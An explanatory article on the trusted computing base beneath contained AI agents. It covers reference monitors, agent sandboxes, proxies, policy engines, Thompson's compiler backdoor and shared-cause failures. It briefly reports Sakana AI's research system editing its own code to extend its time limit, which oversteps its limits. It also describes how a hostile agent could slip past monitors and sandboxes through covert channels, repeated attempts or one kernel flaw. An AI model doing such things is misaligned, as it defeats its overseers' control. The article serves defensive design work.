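# The trusted computing base beneath AI agent containment, and who provides it

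## What a trusted computing base is, and what lies beneath a contained agent

A computer system's trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, software and people whose failure could break a given security policy, which is a set of rules about who may do what. The term comes from American military computing of the 1970s and 1980s and is now also used for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other services, often with little supervision. Organisations that run agents usually contain them by restricting the files and networks they can reach, and by checking and recording their actions. The platform is everything that the agent and these safeguards run on, including hosts, networks, identity systems and shared services. A provider is an organisation that operates or supplies part of the platform, such as a cloud company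 or, often, the company that made the model.

### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained why no machine then on sale could safely allow this. Existing defences kept outsiders out, but the new threat was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run programs. The study concluded that a defence against such a user had to lie in whatever controls the running of programs. A contained agent is in much the same position as that user, because it has legitimate access and is often meant to run arbitrary code.

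The study proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, because it gives no protection if a program can alter it. It must always be invoked, because, Anderson reasoned, any programs that run without the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

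Anderson assessed a Honeywell operating system, GCOS III, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when doing routine work for a user, such as input and output. The whole operating system would therefore have had to count as the reference monitor, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. Several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

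The concept also rested on the assumptions that the system had identified its users correctly, that guards and locks protected the machine, that communications were secure and that the hardware worked. Security has depended on providers since the field began. Nearly all manufacturers maintained their machines' operating systems, and Anderson saw no way to guarantee that nobody had left a hidden entrance in a system maintained this way.

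The broader term exists largely because few commercial systems could meet the third requirement. The Orange Book, named after its cover, contains the US Department of Defense's (1985) criteria for rating computer systems, first issued in 1983. The criteria had to cover both systems with a small security kernel at their centre and systems whose checking mechanism was too large or complex to analyse fully. The term "trusted computing base" (TCB) covers both the kernel and the larger mechanism. In the worst case the TCB is the entire system, and the Orange Book warns that confidence becomes harder to justify as the amount of code in the TCB grows.

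Its glossary defines the TCB as all the protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy, including hardware and firmware. It adds that enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right settings, such as a user's clearance. This definition leaves people out of the TCB even though security depends on them. For agents, it makes more sense to include them. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that limits what agents can do, includes the human operator who approves an action in its TCB, along with the Python interpreter, the storage system and the host operating system.

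*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the trusted computing base as the small amount of software and hardware on which security depends, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. Its example is a digitally signed message, which a reader can fetch from an untrusted place over an untrusted network and still be sure who signed it, so neither the storage nor the network belongs to the base. The paper adds that a part outside the base can still fail by denying access it should have granted, but it cannot grant access it should have denied. It calls such a system "fail-secure".

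Calling a part "trusted" here means that security depends on it, not that it deserves confidence. A part is "trustworthy" if there is good reason to think it will work correctly. System software with an undiscovered flaw can be trusted without being trustworthy. A well-tested calculator program on the same machine may be trustworthy even though no security policy depends on it. Every trusted part is something that could fail and compromise security, so security engineers try to reduce the number of trusted parts before they look for evidence about the ones that remain.

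### AI control

AI control means measures meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI system is trying to cause it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes alignment as the effort to keep agents from attempting bad behaviour, and control as the effort to keep any attempts from succeeding. The term dates from December 2023. A control evaluation tests whether such measures hold against an AI system that the testers assume to be hostile. Because the testers can't then count on the agent's good behaviour, they have to rely more on the platform.

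### One action, from output to effect

Suppose an agent is repairing a program and decides to install a package to get a software library that its machine lacks. The command is only a few words long, but many things have to go right for it to be safe.

Redwood Research, the non-profit whose researchers coined the term AI control, gives a good account of the upper layers beneath an agent in *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*. It distinguishes three computers that people often conflate as "the machine that the AI agent is running on". The inference server holds the model and produces its text. The scaffold server runs the scaffold, the program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it asks for. The execution server runs the agent's code. Redwood Research expects these to be logically separate, and probably physically separate, even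 at fairly careless organisations. For example, when an Anthropic model works as an agent on someone's laptop, the model's weights (the numbers that constitute it) stay in Anthropic's data centre and the commands run on the laptop, so the agent is no better placed to steal the weights than any other outsider.

First, the scaffold sends the task, the standing instructions and the history so far to the inference server. The model returns text in an agreed format, in this case a request to run the install command. The command has not run yet, and Redwood Research identifies this moment before execution as the natural place for safety checks. Two kinds are common. A policy engine is software that permits or denies the request according to written rules, such as a list of approved package sources. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reviews the agent's actions and flags or blocks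 suspicious ones. Doubtful cases may go to a person.

If the request passes, the scaffold sends the command to the execution server, which runs it inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and processes running code can reach. Installing a package requires network access, which the sandbox typically provides through a single proxy that forwards requests only to approved addresses. An identity system establishes which agent or person is behind the request and issues credentials for it. The package service then delivers code that strangers may have written, and installation often runs some of that code immediately. A package service failed in one of OpenAI's incidents in 2026. A log store records the action, and the scaffold adds the command's output to the history for the model's next turn.

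All of this runs on lower layers that don't appear in the command. The host kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the sandbox's files and processes separate from the rest. On a rented machine, a hypervisor divides one physical computer among several customers. Firmware, the software built into the hardware, starts the machine before the hypervisor or kernel loads, and the chip executes the instructions and enforces the boundaries in memory. A flaw in a lower layer usually exposes everything above it, and each layer has administrators who can change how it behaves.

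The last column of the table shows a common arrangement for an organisation that rents its machines and reaches its model over the internet. An AI company with its own data centres provides many more of the listed components itself.

| Part | What it must do correctly | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Run the intended model, return its real output to the right session, keep the weights out of reach | The model developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model |
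| Scaffold server | Read the output correctly, submit every action to the checks, carry out only what they allow | The organisation deploying the agent, or the model developer if the agent is its product |
| Policy engine | Apply the current rules to every request | The deploying organisation, which also writes the rules |
| Monitor | Recognise a harmful action, even an innocent-looking one, in time to stop it | The deploying organisation, often using a developer's model |
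| Identity system | Tie each request to the right agent or person and issue credentials no broader than the task | A cloud or identity company; the deploying organisation sets the permissions |
| Execution server | Run the commands it receives and hold no secrets the agent should not have | The deploying organisation on rented machines, or a user on a laptop |
| Sandbox | Confine code to the permitted files, processes and connections | The deploying organisation or a sandbox vendor |
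| Network proxy | Carry all outgoing traffic and forward it to approved addresses only | The deploying organisation or its cloud company |
| Package service | Deliver the right package unaltered and open no other route out | The deploying organisation for an internal copy, a public registry behind it |
| Log store | Accept every entry and let nobody alter or delete it | The deploying organisation, usually on cloud storage |
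| Host kernel | Keep the sandbox apart from the rest of the machine | The deploying organisation, or the cloud company in a managed service |
| Hypervisor | Keep different customers' virtual machines apart | The cloud company |
| Firmware | Start the machine with genuine, current software | Hardware makers write it; the cloud company installs it |
| Chip | Execute instructions correctly and enforce memory boundaries | The chip maker designs it; the cloud company owns it |
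| Administrators | Enter the right settings, approve only what they understand, protect their own accounts | Staff of every organisation above |

The deploying organisation writes the rules and settings and rents most of what lies below them. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* counts setup as part of the TCB, including user accounts, lists of trusted machines and the permissions on every resource. Vendors write the code once, but setup differs at each installation and less skilled people usually do it, so Lampson expects it to be wrong most of the time.

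Keeping the three servers apart puts the checks beyond the agent's reach. Sakana AI, a company that built an automated research system, let the system execute code on the same machine that ran its scaffold. According to Redwood Research, the system edited its own code to extend its time limit, and on another occasion it used so much disk space that the computer crashed. Because the system could change the time limit, the limit failed the first of Anderson's requirements. Separation also weakens when the agent is assigned to write software for the scaffold or inference servers, as it may be inside an AI company. Whoever reviews and deploys that code then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

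### Where designers draw the line

Recent designs for containing agents each come with a list of trusted components, and the lists differ a good deal. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which covers agents that delegate work to one another, lists the identity provider, the policy engine and the gateway that enforces its decisions, the signed policy configuration, the approval service and the audit store. It assumes that an adversary cannot compromise any of these. It lists no kernel, hypervisor or chip, although the listed services all presumably run on such components.

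*Kairos* (2026) restates the three requirements of a reference monitor and defines a TCB that extends to lower layers, consisting of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. It places the agent and its model outside the TCB, as potential adversaries. Everything the agent does to the outside world must pass through the monitor before it becomes irreversible. The one exception is the text that an agent using a frontier model exchanges with the company that serves the model. *Kairos* treats this connection as internal because it assumes that the model provider does not collude with the attacker. If a colluding provider could break the policy, the provider belongs to the TCB, even though *Kairos* does not list it there.

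Whether the model itself belongs in the TCB is disputed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and system prompt in the TCB, but also treats the model as an untrusted generator of code whose output needs validation. These positions are compatible if the first concerns tampering with the model and the second concerns what an intact model may produce, though the survey's definition does not make this distinction explicit.

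In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) consider the model a central part of the TCB in many agent systems, and see this as a serious problem. The parts of a traditional TCB behave the same way each time, but a language model may not, and nobody can prove that it will always apply a policy. If a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% of cases where it fails. They think building provable defences on such a base is hard and perhaps impossible.

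Specifying the policy resolves much of the disagreement. If the rule is that the agent may not touch a certain server, a firewall that blocks the route enforces it even if the model is hostile. If the rule is that the agent may edit a customer's files but only in the customer's interest, no firewall can tell good edits from bad ones, so security depends on the judgement of the model or of a monitor. If the monitor is also an AI model, security still depends on a model's judgement. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents with two AI classifiers inside its TCB, and concedes that nobody has yet characterised how well they resist attack in this role. It adds that one of them might be removed if fixed rules and enforcement in the kernel prove expressive enough.

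### Two policies, two bases

The Department of Defense wrote in the Orange Book that a system is secure only with respect to some specific policy, so no platform has a single TCB. In Lampson's example, an office network's policy lets its machines reach the web and nothing else, and allows no access from outside. The TCB is then just the firewall and its settings. If the policy also forbids running software from the internet, the TCB grows to include the browser and the settings that disable downloads.

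Two policies for a contained agent show the same thing. One is to keep the agent off the internet, except for the approved package source. This requires the sandbox, the proxy, the package service, the network settings, the kernel and everything under the kernel to work correctly. It may also depend on the scaffold. The fuller version of Redwood Research's design shows two routes to the internet, one from the execution server and one from the scaffold, where a browsing tool might run. Even a perfect sandbox on the execution server would not block the route from the scaffold. The policy does not depend on the log store, because erasing the logs would not let any messages out.

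The other policy is to keep a true record of what the agent did. This depends heavily on the log store and on whichever component observes the actions and writes the entries. It also depends on the identity system, because an entry that names the wrong agent is false. If something other than the proxy records the traffic, the proxy could fail completely and leave the agent free to use the internet for a day without making the record false.

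*Right to History* (2026) builds a system around this second policy. The system trusts a small kernel, which checks actions and logs them, and treats the agents, their tools and the network as untrusted. The log is a Merkle tree, a structure of linked digital fingerprints that makes later alterations detectable. The design relies on the assumptions that the kernel's code implements the protocol correctly, which the project has not yet verified by machine, and that the processor and storage work.

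Cryptography can shrink the trusted computing base somewhat. Under Lampson and colleagues' argument about signed messages, a log store that holds signed entries need not be trusted to keep them genuine, because a reader can check each signature. Checking that the log is complete is harder, because if the store silently drops the last hour of entries, every remaining signature is still valid. Someone therefore has to keep a count or fingerprint of the log somewhere else.

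The two bases differ near the top of the table and converge towards the bottom. If the sandbox, the proxy and the log writer share a host, one flaw in that host's kernel can let the agent escape the sandbox, bypass the proxy and falsify the log. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that people had counted as separate. A stolen administrator account can have the same effect without any flaw in the software. Lampson recommends redundant layers of defence, arguing that an attacker will struggle to exploit flaws in all of them at once, but admits that they offer no guarantee. Redundant layers help much less when they run on the same machine or can be controlled from the same account.

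Two hardware features are meant to shrink this lower part of the base. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host's operator should be unable to read or change. In remote attestation, hardware or a platform signs a statement of which code it loaded, and someone elsewhere can check it. Where both work, the base for the secrecy and integrity of whatever runs inside the protected area no longer includes the hypervisor or the cloud company's administrators, but it still includes the chip and its maker. The operator can still switch the machine off, so neither feature helps enforce a policy that requires the monitor to be running at all times, unless the agent stops when the monitor does.

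## What theory says about trusted parts

Hardware protection can remove some parts from the trusted computing base, but people still have to rely on the rest. Computer scientists worked out in the 1970s and 1980s why this reliance is hard to justify. Most of their reasoning applies to AI agents, although none of them had to deal with a safeguard that was a language model.

### The confinement problem

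In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Known techniques could already keep the service from reading the customer's other data, but not from passing on the data that the customer had to give it. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem. A service that does its job badly leaves wrong outputs as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. A company whose agent repairs confidential code is in the customer's position, because the agent has to read the code to repair it.

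Lampson sorted possible leaks by the channel that carries them. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as files. Legitimate channels carry information the outsider is entitled to receive, such as the bill for the service's work, in which the service could encode something extra. Covert channels were never intended for communication. If two programs share a machine, for example, one can affect how fast the other runs, and the second can observe the change. A suitable code will get a message through reliably however small the effect, though perhaps very slowly.

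One sure remedy is to forbid a confined program to call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because it rules out calls even to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that allocates memory and processor time. The workable rule is that any program a confined program calls must itself be either trusted or confined.

This rule explains why an agent's trusted computing base grows as the agent becomes more useful. Each service the agent may call must either run under the agent's own restrictions or join the base. OpenAI's package service, which failed in 2026, did neither safely. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, agents in separate sandboxes shared the service, which gave them a link to one another and a route to the internet.

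Lampson thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible, but its designers would have to list and block every channel. He also thought no rigorous method was likely to find them all in even a moderately complex system. To block a covert channel, the supervisor would have to make the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern the customer had chosen, perhaps by slowing the program down. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but covert ones only with an unreasonable loss. Hiding the time from a program is especially difficult because its users have their own clocks.

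A covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*. Tests that check each part against its specification can therefore miss the channel, unless the specification covers things like timing and load.

Lampson's easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the secret. At ten bits a second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 25,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit cryptographic key would take less than half a minute. A limit that protects the weights may therefore fail to protect the key or to stop two agents from exchanging a brief signal.

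### Small mechanisms and few privileges

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained the difficulty more generally. Security is a negative requirement because the system must prevent every unauthorised act, and proving that it does requires anticipating every threat. No complete method existed for building large systems without security flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles drawn from experience.

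One of these principles, economy of mechanism, matches Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a further reason for keeping the mechanism small. People notice most software errors because something stops working, but an error that opens an unwanted path to data can go unnoticed for years, since normal use doesn't involve trying that path. Finding such errors requires techniques like line-by-line inspection, which are practical only if the mechanism is small.

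Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user gets only the access their job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. It also changes which parts belong to the trusted computing base. A log writer that can only add entries to a file can't let an agent onto the internet. If it runs with administrator rights over the host, a flaw in it might let the agent out, so keeping the agent offline then depends on the log writer too.

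Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a list of permitted addresses tends to block something that somebody needs, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden addresses leaves a route open and nobody has a reason to notice.

The principles sometimes conflict. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every access checked, and sending all agents' traffic through one gateway makes this easier to verify. But they also wanted as little shared mechanism as possible, because anything that several users share may carry information between them, and every user has to be satisfied that it is safe. A reasonable compromise is a gateway that stores nothing that one agent can write and another can read. Requiring two people to approve a risky action means that deceiving one person is not enough to get it approved, but it also adds mechanism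 to inspect.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Line-by-line inspection assumes that the code people read is the code the machine runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how this assumption can fail. The weak point is the compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into an executable that a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version translates the next.

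Thompson began with the fact that a program can print an exact copy of its own source code, including any amount of extra material. A compiler can also keep information that has been removed from its source. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognise a new symbol for a certain character. They write the character's number into the compiler's source, build a new compiler, and then replace the number in the source with the symbol. The new compiler can translate this source correctly even though the number no longer appears there.

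Thompson combined the two ideas. He altered a C compiler so that it would mistranslate the Unix login program, which would then accept a password Thompson knew as well as the real one. Anybody reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations whenever it compiled itself. After building this compiler, Thompson could remove both alterations from the source, and every compiler descended from it would still contain them.

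Thompson concluded that no amount of source code scrutiny protects people from untrusted code. The same attack could start from any program that handles other programs, or from processor microcode, and it gets harder to detect at lower levels. A sandbox's trusted computing base therefore includes the compiler that built the sandbox, even if nobody has run that compiler for a year, and the compiler that built that compiler.

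For a long time there was no practical defence. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed one from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. The obvious check is to have a compiler, A, compile its own source and see whether an identical A comes out. A corrupt compiler can pass, because it reproduces its own corruption. Wheeler's check brings in an unrelated compiler, T. In the simplest case it works as follows:

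1. T compiles the source of A. The result, B, should behave as that source specifies, but its machine instructions will differ from A's because T translates in its own way.
2. B compiles the source of A again, producing C.
3. A separate program compares C with A, bit by bit.

If A is uncorrupted, A and B are two translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input, and C will be identical to A. If A is corrupt and T is not, C will lack the corruption, so it will differ from A. Often a different compiler, such as an earlier version, built A, and step 1 then uses that parent's source. The general test is whether c(s_A, c(s_P, T)) = A, where c(s, k) is the result of compiling source s with compiler k, s_A is the source of A, and s_P is the source of its parent.

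Wheeler formally proved that a match means the executable corresponds to its source, provided that certain assumptions hold. The method also worked in practical trials on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. In the Lisp trial, the result matched the uncorrupted version of the compiler and differed from the corrupted one.

The test assumes that T, the machines, the comparison program and the means of obtaining the source contain nothing malicious that affects the result. It also assumes that T interprets the programming language as the source requires, and that the compiler under test always gives the same output from the same input, which reproducible builds also need. Finally, it assumes that the tester examines the executable that people actually run. Since testers will rarely prove all this, Wheeler compares a successful test to a legal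 proof, not a mathematical one.

It may seem that Wheeler has only moved the problem from A to T. That would be true if T simply built every new version of A, because an attacker could then corrupt T alone. As a separate check, T forces the attacker to corrupt both compilers in ways that have the same effect on this source. The defender can pick T at the last minute, repeat the test with other compilers, or write one and keep it secret. I find no reason to doubt

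 that this favours the defender wherever an unrelated compiler exists.

Somebody still has to read the source, because a match doesn't show that it is harmless. The tester must also have the source, which rules out most outsiders when a provider keeps its code closed. The method is even harder to apply to chips, because comparing two chips for equality is difficult, a result for one chip doesn't apply to the next, and manufacturers often withhold the necessary details even from the chips' designers.

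### Whether an AI model can be a safeguard

Wheeler's method relies on source code that specifies what an executable should do. A language model has no equivalent. Its developers have the training data and training program, but neither specifies which actions the model will approve.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trusted computing base as probabilistic and opaque if it contains a model. They compare relying on such a base to building memory protection on a hardware switch that works only most of the time.

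A model has no precise specification of what it should allow, and without one nobody can prove that it will enforce a policy. Randomness alone isn't the obstacle. Cryptography also tolerates some chance of failure, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, but cryptographers can bound that chance under stated assumptions. Removing the randomness wouldn't solve this, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still give a wrong answer when an attacker alters the input.

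In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) place language models, summarisers and classifiers outside the trusted computing base. The base includes the policy engine, the sandbox controls, the audit system and the layer through which all actions pass. The system treats a model's output only as a proposal, and fixed rules must allow an action before it can affect the outside world.

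When fixed rules can express the policy, this arrangement lets engineers check the rules and the code that enforces them without understanding the model, and replace the model without redoing the security argument. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that, if enforcement is correct, tightening the rules never permits an action that the old rules blocked. Retraining a model does not guarantee that previously blocked actions stay blocked.

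Designers can also do more with fixed rules by choosing a better place to apply them. A rule about mouse clicks can't express much, because the same click may open a page or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues cite ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce. Another system, CaMeL, has the agent write its plan as a program first, so ordinary software tools can analyse where data will go.

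But some policies need judgement. Suppose an agent may send documents outside the company unless they are sensitive. A policy engine can reliably block every document labelled "sensitive", but something has to assign the labels. Sharma and Shah accept that this may take a probabilistic classifier, and that their guarantee covers only what happens after the classifier assigns a label. If it labels a confidential contract as public, the engine applies its rule correctly and the contract leaves the company. This failure breaks the policy, so the classifier belongs to the trusted computing base by definition, even though Sharma and Shah place it outside.

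The same difficulty arises when a series of permitted actions adds up to something harmful, such as a gradual leak or a slow weakening of security settings. Sharma and Shah concede that checking each action separately is not enough, and that detecting a suspicious pattern may again require a probabilistic classifier.

Writing the rules also requires judgement. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. A tight policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. The user may then ask for a summary, which requires different permissions. No developer can write a separate policy for every request in advance, and if a language model writes the policies, the engine will enforce any mistakes the model makes.

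*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating requests into formal rules and verifying the translation. The rules would have to agree with the original request in every situation the agent could reach. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, any automatic check of this agreement is probabilistic, and making it reliable remains an open problem. Asking a person to approve each action also leaves judgement in the trusted computing base, since people misunderstand what they are approving.

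Even where a policy needs judgement, fixed rules can limit the harm from a mistake. If a customer service agent can write only to the customer whose case is open, a message that a monitor wrongly allows will expose information only to that customer.

### Illustration: eight parts that must all hold

If the failure of any one trusted part breaks a policy, then adding parts makes the policy more likely to fail. Suppose a policy depends on eight such parts, each with a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 3.9%. With four parts, it would be about 2.0%.

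These failure rates are invented, and real parts differ in how likely they are to fail. If one of the eight had a 5% chance of failing, the total would rise to 8.3%, and most of the risk would come from that part. The calculation also covers only the probability that the policy breaks, not the probability that harm follows.

Whether or not the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed eight times 0.5%, or 4%. The chance is lower if the parts tend to fail together, and it falls to 0.5% if they always do.

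### Illustration: two layers that share failures

Whether safeguards fail independently matters far more when they back each other up. Suppose an agent can do damage only if two layers both fail, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both layers fail 0.01% of the time. But if the layers run on one host, a single kernel flaw may defeat both.

Reliability engineers often estimate the risk of layers failing together with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction of each component's failures, β, comes from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and β is a tenth, a shared cause disables both 0.1% of the time. Each layer also fails separately 0.9% of the time, and these separate failures coincide 0.0081% of the time. Both layers are therefore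 down together about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if they were independent.

For n layers that each fail with probability q, the chance that all fail is approximately βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
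| 100% | 1% | 1% |

When a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third layer barely reduces the risk. Halving the shared fraction would cut the risk from two layers to about 0.06%. Moving one safeguard to a separate host with separate administrators may therefore reduce risk more than adding another to the same host. Nuclear engineers, who have used such models for decades, look for shared designs, hardware, installation and maintenance. On an agent's platform, the equivalents include a shared kernel, cloud account or language model.

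Parts built separately can still fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of a program that people at two universities had written independently from one specification. The versions were individually very reliable across a million tests, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Wheeler suggests that an unusually complex part of a specification can lead different programmers to make the same mistake.

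Supporters of writing multiple versions attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Independence failed in one experiment, so it can't be taken for granted. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with them. If one model writes all the versions, they may share its mistakes.

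This objection doesn't defeat Wheeler's compiler test, because the test requires much less than general independence between the compilers. It fails only if both mistranslate one particular piece of source code in the same way, and they are very unlikely to acquire the same self-reproducing corruption by accident.

Measuring β for a real platform would be difficult. To be 95% confident that two layers fail together no more than 0.01% of the time, a tester would need about 30,000 representative trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the far lower failure rates that aircraft and other life-critical systems require.

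All these calculations assume that failures happen by chance, but a hostile agent can choose what to try and can try again. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, independently each time, an agent that makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. The agent also has good reason to concentrate on flaws that would defeat several layers at once, so an estimate of β based on accidental failures would probably be too low.

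## What sandboxes, proxies and policy engines leave trusted

A program can compute on its own, but to open a file, start another program or send a message, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Sandboxes limit what an agent's code can do by controlling these calls, and they differ mainly in which software handles a call from hostile code. That software has to respond safely to everything the agent could try, so it is always part of the trusted computing base.

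### Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

A container is an ordinary process with a restricted view of the machine. Before the program starts, a tool such as Docker configures the host kernel to give the program its own set of files, processes and network connections, limit its memory and processor time, and block some kinds of system call. The same kernel then handles every system call the program makes, along with those from all the other containers on the machine. The trusted computing base therefore includes Docker, its settings and every part of the host kernel that the program can reach. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than the system that Anderson judged too large to verify, although no single machine uses all of it.

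Operating-system sandboxes, such as Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, also rely on the host kernel. They run one program under rules about files and connections, usually on a machine where someone is doing other work. This adds the user's other programs to the trusted computing base, because an editor or version-control tool outside the sandbox may act on files that the agent can write. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Pillar Security found trusted programs acting on such files.

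gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary process in user space, the part of the system without special privileges. It handles the program's system calls itself and makes only a limited range of calls to the host kernel, while a helper process opens files for it. An attacker who takes over the user-space kernel still has to get past the host kernel, through a much narrower opening. The base gains the user-space kernel and its helper, but a flaw in some rarely used part of the host kernel matters less because the program can't reach it.

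In a virtual machine, the program runs on its own kernel, the guest kernel. An agent can take full control of that kernel and still be confined to the virtual machine. The hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. A program on the host, the device model, imitates the disk, network card and other hardware that the guest uses. QEMU, a widely used device model, can imitate many kinds of hardware. MicroVMs such as Amazon's Firecracker offer only the few devices a server program needs, so hostile code has less device code to attack. On Linux, the usual hypervisor, KVM, is part of the host kernel, so the host kernel stays in the trusted base here too. Confidential virtual machines aim to remove the need to trust the hypervisor for secrecy, but the chip must still be trusted.

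*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that large inference providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software uses Docker because it is fast and compatible. A single company may use several kinds of sandbox. The table shows the choices Anthropic has described for its Claude products, as listed by the software developer Willison (2026).

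| Runtime | What handles the program's system calls | What has to hold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host kernel, under rules for that process | Host kernel, rules, other programs that act on the agent's files | Claude Code on a user's own machine |
| Container | The host kernel | Host kernel, container tool, settings | Much open-source agent software |
| gVisor | A user-space kernel | User-space kernel, its helper, a narrow part of the host kernel | Claude.ai |
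| Full virtual machine | The guest's own kernel | Hypervisor, device model and its libraries, host kernel | Claude Cowork |
| MicroVM | The guest's own kernel | Hypervisor, small device model, host kernel | *Kairos* |

Every system in the table requires trust in the chip, the firmware and the host's administrators. It also matters whether the scaffold runs inside the sandbox. With Willison's sandbox servers, released in November 2026, the scaffold stays outside and only the agent's code runs inside. This keeps the agent's credentials away from the code, but the scaffold still reads the code's output and runs with the user's ordinary access.

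### Network proxies

The proxy, rather than any of these runtimes, decides which websites an agent may reach, provided the operator has blocked every other route out. When code in the sandbox requests a connection, the proxy checks the destination against a list of allowed sites. If it finds a match, it opens its own connection and relays the traffic. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can identify the site but not what the agent does there. A stricter one decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again, so it can allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads.

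A proxy can also keep passwords and access keys out of the sandbox. In Deno Sandbox, a commercial service that Willison describes, code is given only a placeholder for each key. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request goes to the site the key belongs to. Code in the sandbox can still use the key at that site, but it can't read it or send it elsewhere. Keeping the keys secret now depends on the proxy, which holds all users' keys and handles hostile traffic.

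The trusted computing base includes the proxy's code, its list of approved services, and the rule that forces traffic through the proxy. It also includes each service on the list, to the extent that the service can store data or pass it on. If anyone can upload files to an approved service, data can leave through it. Anthropic missed a route of this kind through one of its own services.

### One policy decision

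A policy engine controls what the agent does once it reaches a service. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each thing the agent does to a principal (whoever is asking), an action, a resource and a condition.

Suppose a customer service agent tries to refund £40 on order 7731. A typical system would handle it like this:

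1. A gateway holds the agent's call. It takes the agent's identity, and that of the employee it works for, from the signed-in session and not from anything the agent has written.
2. The gateway sends the policy engine the principal (this agent, for this employee), the action (refund), the resource (order 7731) and the context (£40, case 212 open).
3. The engine looks up the customer on case 212, the owner of order 7731 and any earlier refunds.
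4. It applies a rule that permits refunds of up to £50 if the order belongs to the customer on the open case and nobody has refunded it before. All the conditions hold, so the engine permits the refund. If no rule had matched, it would have refused.
5. The gateway carries out the refund and records the decision.

The policy engine does very little, so programmers could test it thoroughly or even prove it correct. It would still pay out too much if the rule's author had typed £500 instead of £50. If the agent can edit case files, it can change which customer is on case 212, and the engine will then correctly apply the rule to a false fact. The trusted computing base therefore includes the case, order and payment records, along with everyone and everything that can alter them, which can easily make it larger than the sandbox's.

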